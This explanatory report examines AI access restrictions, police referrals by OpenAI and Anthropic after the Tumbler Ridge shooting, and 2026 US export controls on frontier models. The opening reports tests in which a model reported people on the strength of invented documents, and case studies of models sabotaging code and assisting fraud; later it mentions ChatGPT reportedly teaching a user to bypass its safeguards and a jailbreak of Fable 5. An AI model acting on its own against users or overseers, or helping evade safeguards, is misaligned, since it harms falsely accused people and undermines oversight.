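These tests weaken the claim that the alignment-based approach gives governments nothing to collect. A model with strong moral values and access to email could report people to the authorities even if no law required it to. It also can't check whether its evidence is genuine. Claude Opus 4 acted on documents that researchers had invented, and a dishonest employee could plant similar documents to get a colleague investigated. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very low error rate would produce many false accusations.

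Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be justified in principle. But it tells Claude, for now, to basically rule out doing so without authorisation, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no established way of handling such reports. Claude can raise concerns with the people it is working for or refuse to continue.

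The rule applies to the model, not to Anthropic, and AI companies can still refer users to the police after their staff have reviewed a conversation. A written rule also does not guarantee that a model will behave well. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models from several developers coaching whistleblowers, sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Helping a person to report something is much less drastic than sending the report, but the model is still getting involved in a decision that its developer may have wanted to leave to people.

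### Combining training with access restrictions

Some researchers are developing training methods to make access restrictions work better. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store dangerous knowledge in separate modules of a model. The provider can switch on a virology module for a vaccine researcher and leave it off for everyone else. In experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, one model could approximate several models, each trained without a different category of dangerous data. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used the method in Claude or tested it on a frontier model.

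O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler option for hosted models, in which a company could filter dangerous information out of the training data and let the model look it up in a database when working for a trusted user. Both ideas still require someone to decide whom to trust, but only people who need the dangerous material would have to prove who they are.

Good training can therefore replace identity checks when a request is harmful whoever makes it, such as one for a sexual deepfake of a real person, but not when legitimate users need the same help as attackers, as they often do in software security.

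Refusals also last only as long as the developer controls the weights, so the alignment-based approach depends on at least one access restriction, keeping the weights private.

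## What followed when AI companies began reporting users to the police?

A company that keeps its model's weights private can inspect what people ask the model, so it sometimes learns that a user may be planning violence. Closing the account takes away one tool but doesn't warn anybody. To warn someone, the company has to make a police referral, which means telling law enforcement about a user on its own initiative. OpenAI made few referrals until 2026, when it began making many more after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. It had closed the shooter's account eight months before the attack without telling the police.

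### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described gun violence over several days. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that some employees thought the messages might signal real violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, the company's threshold for alerting police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it found no credible or imminent planning. It banned the account for breaking its rules.

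Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack. The Canadian law clinic CIPPIC refers to "various accounts". Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's customer service had encouraged other users who lost their accounts to open new ones.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, wounded more than two dozen other people and shot herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack.

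When the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the earlier ban, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened new legislation. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI wrote to Solomon that if it discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In the letter, OpenAI described work on its referral criteria over "the past several months", so part of the change probably began before the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised publicly.

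In April, victims' families filed seven lawsuits alleging wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to warn the police. That month, an American journalist also published some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. According to the journalist, ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026).

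Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved the victims. The police already knew Van Rootselaar, having dealt with her several times over her mental health. If they had received a tip in June 2025, they might have found no grounds to act, or they might have taken the earlier contacts more seriously.

### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the day before the families' lawsuits became public, describes how a conversation can reach the police. Software, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, first flags possible rule violations. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the case, find grounds for a ban, or send it on for closer examination. In the limited number of cases that get an in-depth investigation, staff rate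 the overall risk against structured criteria and can consult experts in mental health and behaviour. OpenAI notifies law enforcement if the conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

OpenAI's test was also "imminent and credible" in June 2025, but the company now applies it considerably more loosely, because a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. Police can check details such as a school, a weapon and a date. If an officer visits someone who has violent preoccupations but has given no such details, the officer may be able to do little except talk to that person.

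Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal against a referral to the police. A user may first learn of a referral when officers arrive at their home.

OpenAI's staff had argued about when to report users to the police before the shooting. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, they went through about ten cases to settle the criteria, according to Mint. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users. The company pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It didn't report a teenager in Texas who acted out a shooting at his school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, he has not attacked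 anyone, but a police visit might still have been a sensible precaution, even if he never intended to.

AI companies don't refer every kind of dangerous misuse to the police. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI suspended accounts that had asked for these recipes but told the authorities about none of them, and that the law didn't require it to. Many of those users may have been merely curious, but this is the kind of misuse most often used to justify restrictions on frontier models.

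### How many referrals, and what came of them?

OpenAI had previously made roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources. On 30 October 2026 the company announced that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 times the upper estimate of its earlier rate.

The increase has several possible causes. OpenAI has more users, its criteria are looser, its detection may be better, and it now has reason to fear lawsuits. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. Without data on outcomes, readers can't tell how many referrals were good tips and how many led to pointless police visits.

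OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected a child, but it isn't one of the 200. The man's detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter started.

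A fuller account may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its six-monthly safety reports. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to any particular figures.

Anthropic does not publish the number of referrals it makes. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* found at least three conversations with Claude that had reached the police since August 2026, and a fourth case followed in South Korea. The table also includes the Brazilian case and an earlier one from Florida.

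| Place | Chatbot | What the user reportedly wrote | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, March | ChatGPT | Talk of killing his former girlfriend | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |
| Brazil, by June | ChatGPT | Plans to kill his son and attack police | 54 days in custody; denies guilt |
| San Antonio, August | Claude | Questions about shooting at a nearby primary school | Arrest on a felony charge |
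| San Francisco, August | Claude | Threat against Anthropic's chief executive, with a claim to have bought a rifle | No arrest |
| Florida, September | Claude | Threat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office | Felony charge |
| South Korea, November | Claude | Threat to bomb Anthropic's headquarters | Home search; no explosives and no charge by 2 December |

These six cases reached the news, often through an arrest, so they probably make referrals look more productive than they are. Even so, only one of the six has ended in a conviction.

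The Korean case shows what a mistaken or doubtful referral can involve. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026), a man in his forties wrote the threat on 24 November because Claude's answers had annoyed him. Anthropic alerted the FBI immediately, the FBI asked the Korean police for help, and investigators traced his internet address to a flat in Namyangju. Officers searched the flat eight days after he wrote the message, which would have been ample time for him to act if he had been serious. They decided there was no danger, and the man told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke.

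Anthropic's privacy policy permits such a disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. This written standard is broader than OpenAI's because it includes harm to property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. It is not known how widely Anthropic uses it.

Prosecutors also face the question of whether a message can be a criminal threat if the user may have intended only a machine to read it. The woman charged in Florida called her conversation a diary. The state's law covers written threats made in any manner that lets another person view them. A diary that a company's reviewers can open may meet that description, in which case the monitoring that uncovers the threat could also be part of what makes it a crime.

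### Requests from governments

Referrals are different from government requests, in which an official asks a company for data. OpenAI answers these requests only when they come with valid legal process, such as a warrant, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's half-yearly figures, including the latest in its *Trust & transparency*, show that the number of requests has grown quickly.

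| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as a name or payment record | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Content requests nearly doubled in the six months to June 2026, and requests for account details rose 2.8-fold. ChatGPT's growth must explain some of this. But the number of users would have had to nearly triple in half a year to explain the whole rise in requests for account details, which is unlikely for a service that already had hundreds of millions. Police forces are probably also learning that chatbot records exist and are worth requesting, as they once learned about search histories.

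The rise began well before Tumbler Ridge. Content requests had already grown almost sixfold between late 2024 and late 2025, when OpenAI was still making at most a few dozen referrals a year. The figures also don't show why officials wanted the data. A detective who obtains a murder suspect's prompts, for example, may not care whether the suspect misused the model.

The totals are still very small compared with the number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI answered 62 of the 75 requests by handing over content from 84 accounts. It disclosed data in one of the ten emergencies. These figures exclude US national security demands, which the company is allowed to report only as a range, in this case 0 to 249. In the same period, Anthropic received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and 20 requests for account details, seven of which led to a disclosure.

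OpenAI's referrals to the police now outnumber the requests it receives for content. It received 146 requests in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter, and made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. The periods differ, and a referral may contain only part of a conversation, but the police may now learn about more ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI's voluntary referrals than through warrants.

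### Why most alarms are false

Violent plots are so rare among a chatbot's users that even an excellent detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's billion users are planning violence and give some sign of it in conversation. A detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 990 of the 1,000 but also flags about a million people who are planning nothing, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

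Human review changes this a lot. Suppose reviewers forward 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, and investigators at the next stage are equally accurate.

| Stage | People planning violence | Other people | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After the first review | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| After the investigation | 802 | 100 | 89% |
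| After an investigation with looser criteria | 846 | 500 | 63% |

Two rounds of review turn a nearly useless alarm into a list of about 900 names, most of them correct. But employees have to read the conversations of a million innocent people to produce it, which at ten minutes each would occupy more than 80 full-time reviewers for a year. A company can therefore report very few innocent people to the police while its staff read the private conversations of many more.

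The last row shows what would happen if investigators, after a public scandal, passed on 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. They would send the police about 45 more people who are planning violence and 400 more who aren't. Many people would accept nine unnecessary visits to stop one attack, but fewer might if police visited most real plotters too early to find any evidence.

The example makes human review look more effective than it is, because it assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The post *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, on the forum LessWrong, lists people who could trigger the same flags as a real threat, including a novelist drafting a murder and someone working through dark, intrusive thoughts. A passage realistic enough to fool a classifier may also fool a tired reviewer. The example also assumes that whether a person is planning violence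 doesn't change over time. Van Rootselaar may not have been planning anything in June 2025, in which case even a perfect detector would not have found a plan.

Almost no real error rates have been published. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's data on bans. In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed its decision in 1,700 cases, or about 3%. That could mean that its bans are usually right or that it is reluctant to reverse them. The figures also cover bans for every reason, so they reveal little about bans for violent threats.

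### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would legally require social media and chatbot companies to behave responsibly. Social media platforms without sufficient safeguards would also have to bar children under 16. The bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons on 29 October 2026, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*, an article in a partisan outlet that opposes the government. On 5 December it was still with the Commons heritage committee, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted changes there. After the committee stage, it must pass its remaining stages in the Commons and then the Senate.

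The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to assess companies' safety plans, audit them, issue orders and impose penalties. These powers do not themselves set a rule for when to call the police, and for now OpenAI still sets its own criteria for doing so. The commission could, however, press a chatbot company to lower its threshold when reviewing its safety plan, and later regulations may settle much that is still undecided.

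Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the government wants to settle dozens of key issues by regulation instead of in the bill. One MP defended this by claiming that a bill with all the details would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist finds implausible. He also reports that some MPs have admitted to concerns about compulsory age verification. Age verification, whose method is still undecided, is the part of the bill most likely to increase the collection of personal data, because a platform can't identify children under 16 without checking adults too.

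The Canadian Civil Liberties Association is more worried about speech. Its representative Anaïs Bussières McNicoll told the committee that fear of fines could lead platforms to suppress lawful but controversial posts, and that the bill gives "sweeping powers" to the regulator and the government. CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026) reports that she wants platforms to keep assessing whether their measures endanger privacy and free expression, and a more independent regulator whose members have expertise in both. Her colleague Tamir Israel expects the age limit to face a constitutional challenge.

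Supporters respond with cases of children whom the present system failed. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a paediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, testified that chatbots had given detailed advice on taking an overdose. Lianna McDonald, head of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, said that reports of adults luring children online had risen by 300% since 2020. In CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026), Hepburn also responds to a report from her own institute that called age bans potentially counterproductive. She said the report had considered a ban without the bill's other measures, such as a strong regulator and rules on safe design. MediaPolicy.ca values the bill because public regulation would come before the harm, whereas parents can now only sue a company afterwards.

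This testimony makes a good case for regulating products that children use, but it has little bearing on whether more police referrals would prevent shootings. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before the committee, but an age limit of 16 wouldn't have applied to Van Rootselaar, who was at least 17 when OpenAI banned her. The duty on chatbot companies is more relevant, though its effect depends on details that Parliament may never vote on.

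### Does this confirm the expansion claim?

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI began giving the police more information about its users. This is the kind of growth in surveillance that the expansion claim predicts, but it is less clear that an access restriction caused it. OpenAI had already cut off the shooter's account, and most of the public anger was about the company not telling the police. The anger would have been at least as great if OpenAI had flagged the account, left it open and still said nothing.

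On the other hand, OpenAI had the information it didn't report only because it monitored accounts to enforce its rules. The attack created demand for that information, and the province's lawsuit rests on the fact that the company had identified the user months before the attack. A provider that filtered each request and kept no record would have had no name to pass on.

Several steps of the argument from escalation also fit what happened. Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening another account. Ministers responded by demanding stronger measures, and OpenAI agreed to look harder for returning users. It has since announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT tells people about weapons if its software predicts they are under 18. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that adults whom the software misjudges can correct the mistake through Persona, the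 identity-checking company, so a limit on information about weapons gives some adults a new reason to prove their age. The shooting was less than a year ago, so it is not yet known whether these measures will outlast the emergency.

Canada obtained OpenAI's promises with one meeting and a threat of legislation. A government that can change a company's practice this way doesn't need a new legal power, so no legislature gets to attach conditions. U.S. law also distinguishes between a company searching its users' conversations by choice and doing so because the government made it. The LessWrong post warns that a later government could use a channel built for school shooters to find a journalist's sources or an activist's plans. The known referrals all concern threats of violence instead, and most people would want somebody to check at least some of them. The FBI's role still deserves attention,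 because companies are giving it information about people who live outside the United States and may have no say in its rules. It received the tips about users in Brazil and South Korea and passed them on to Brazil's justice ministry and the South Korean police.

Liability could lead companies to report more conversations or to store fewer. A company that families can sue for ignoring a warning has good reason to report doubtful cases, much as some banks may report too many transactions to protect themselves. It also has a reason to store less, because it can't pass on a conversation it didn't keep or be blamed for ignoring it.

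## What happened when the US government decided who could use frontier models?

Canadian ministers changed OpenAI's conduct by threatening to pass a new law, but in June 2026 the US government used an existing one. Within hours, Anthropic had cut off every customer from its two newest models. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request. Officials then finished a framework for future releases but have not published it.

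### The June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, partly in response to Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides what makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other outside partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

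Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The order added a formal category of model and let officials help choose who would use those models first.

The order's main stated purpose is defence. Agencies had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. They also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Organisations that small were unlikely to be among the roughly 50 partners Anthropic had chosen for Project Glasswing.

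One clause of the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that to create a licensing system lawfully, the administration would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or get a new one from Congress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department invoked an existing statute.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic until further notice to have a licence to export either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever they were. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick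 threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had not previously treated an AI model as a controlled item, or access to one as an export. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a hosted model stays in the United States while people everywhere use it, so it's hard to say what has been exported.

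The letter followed a tip about the Amazon researchers' method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. According to Reddie, the tip reached officials through Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

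The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

### Why a nationality rule leads to identity checks

An internet address suggests where someone is, but not their citizenship. To keep serving Americans under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would have needed to see documents from all of them, so the rule would have reduced privacy even for people it didn't restrict. A passport wouldn't always have been enough, because US export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. A company would have to ask someone with a French passport for immigration papers as well.

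This is harder with business customers, because a firm's programming tools may send requests to an AI model on behalf of hundreds of employees who have no account with the developer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee's indirect use of the model could also count as an export, even inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. As a result, a letter to a single developer could lead thousands of employers to check their employees' nationality.

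Anthropic didn't build such a system in June. When Lutnick first relaxed the rule, on 26 June, he exempted a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. With a list like this, officials know which organisations have access without anyone who works there having to show a passport. Officials can therefore avoid much of the pressure for identity checks by basing access on a criterion other than nationality.

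Passport checks might not have stopped the users Lutnick was most worried about either, since Chinese companies had already gained access to Claude through proxy networks and thousands of fake accounts.

### Was the danger serious enough?

Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was reasonable in general. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. A broad way to bypass those safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos. An official who couldn't yet judge the report might sensibly have preferred a short pause.

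The evidence about this particular bypass was much weaker. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. At least on these examples, the bypass therefore let people do almost nothing they couldn't already do with other models.

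Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside specialists agreed with it. More than 100 people signed an open letter organised by a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They wrote that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media, and that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

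These two points weaken each other somewhat. If other models are nearly as good, defenders didn't lose much by using them for 19 days. The specialists have a stronger case about the bypass, because the bypass only allowed a kind of code review that defenders do every day. Anthropic also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release any new models, since nobody knows how to make one that resists all jailbreaks.

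Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

### The terms for lifting the controls

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. In his letter, he also relied on commitments from Anthropic. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the company agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

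Anthropic announced that it will let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release, and will provide staff and computing power to help. It will also share its misuse reports with the government before publishing them, and notify officials when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks earlier.

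Most of these commitments are about models, but the promise to disclose malicious activity could affect people, because the activity comes from somebody's account. The public descriptions don't make clear whether Anthropic has to name the user. The company could describe a new hacking technique without identifying anyone, but officials who wanted to catch the hacker would ask for more.

Anthropic could often answer them because of its 30-day storage rule for Fable. The rule came before Lutnick's letter, so the government didn't cause the storage, but Anthropic has since promised to tell the government about some of what it finds there.

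### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

The preview began on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Approving each customer, rather than just receiving a list, would let the government exclude a company's critics or competitors, though there is no public evidence that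 officials did so.

OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. It cooperated because it thought cooperating was the quickest way to a full release. On 8 July, after CAISI tested the model further, the administration cleared the model for wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

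The delay lasted 12 days, which is very little time to repair software. Even defenders who fix 15% of their remaining weaknesses a month would fix only about 6% in that time. The delay may have been more useful for checking OpenAI's safeguards.

### The secret framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by the order's deadline at the beginning of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials discussed it with companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

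Fortune (2026) notes that the public and much of the industry don't know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be. Most of what is known comes from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

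The framework exempts open-weight models and reportedly says that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exemption limits how much misuse a review can prevent, since open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking within four to seven months. So far, it is also evidence against the prediction that governments will respond to leaks by restricting open-weight models. Leicht's prediction that developers will eventually need permission to release a model looks more accurate.

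The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) disputes that the framework is voluntary, arguing that the June order in effect created an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, and treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Its main concern is that officials could abuse the system, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

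These critics are right that a company that saw Anthropic lose two products in one evening has a strong reason to volunteer. But the current arrangement has less legal force than an ordinary licensing system, and it gives developers less protection because licensing systems usually have published criteria and a right of appeal.

Some secrecy is justified. If the government published the details of a hacking test, attackers could learn which abilities officials consider most dangerous, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. It's harder to see why the government can't publish how it chooses trusted partners or how a company can challenge a decision.

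John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, made a similar complaint to The National about the June restrictions. "What factors are they using?" he asked. He argues that people who develop or use AI keep their First Amendment rights, including the rights to receive information and speak anonymously. Mandatory identity checks would interfere with anonymity even if the government approved everyone who applied.

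Critics included Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He said that federal policy had become "increasingly draconian and opaque".

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use AI are moving out of open politics and into national security. It calls for shared standards on who gets access, how and when. Lutnick's letter made no exception for British users, although Britain is a close American ally.

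The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, doubts that the government can do the work well. The center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the federal cybersecurity agency, which shares responsibility for the tests, has lost a third of its staff. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for a review, until Trump objected that it could stifle innovation. The center asks what will happen if officials and a developer still disagree after 30 days.

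CAISI has had problems too. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre, which has since changed its name, had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could bring the centre more money and influence, but also makes it harder to trust that its results are independent of politics.

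The administration has a separate voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Under it, companies monitor themselves and bring in outside experts who can raise the alarm, according to *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The new commitments mostly concern models that misbehave on their own, so they do little to settle who may use a model.

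### When Anthropic restricted the Pentagon

Access restrictions can also limit what a government does. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted Anthropic to drop these restrictions. When Anthropic refused, in February 2026, the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that could endanger the government's systems.

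Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

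In June the Commerce Department relied on Anthropic's control over its models to keep foreigners from using them, yet in the Pentagon case the government treated that control as a danger. A government might reasonably want a supplier to be able to cut off foreign spies but not its own soldiers. If it always gets its way, though, companies will be able to restrict anyone's use of their models except the state's.

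Anthropic's refusal gives Americans only limited protection from surveillance. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. An agency could also run an open-weight model, which its developer can't withdraw. And a company can change its terms at any time, whereas a law against mass surveillance would apply whichever supplier the government used. Still, the refusal forced the government to defend its position in public.

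Some people wondered whether the Pentagon dispute had influenced the action against Fable 5. The administration's allies denied it, and the public record doesn't settle the question.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could replace these improvised decisions with a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

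| Proposal | What officials could see | What officials could block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations of models | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Evaluations of models | Any advanced model that they haven't approved for release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Evaluations, and work inside AI companies through government evaluators based there | Dangerous models, and increases in capability beyond a limit they set |

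Despite its name, the MONITOR Act's most distinctive power is over model releases. It would make what happened to GPT-5.6 a general rule, but through a public law that companies could read beforehand.

The SAFE AI Act would probably let officials see the most. Evaluators who work inside a company may be able to reach its logs, so the final text should specify whether they can open users' conversations. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could encourage companies to keep more records in case someone sues. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

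The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Those protections may matter more than which of the three proposals passes, because all three would let officials block a model.

### Control of models and monitoring of people

Power over releases lets a government decide when a company may offer a model and who gets it first. Monitoring individuals means finding out who particular people are or what they do with a model. On the public record, the US government's power over releases grew sharply in 2026. In May it was arranging voluntary tests, and by July it had forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a launch.

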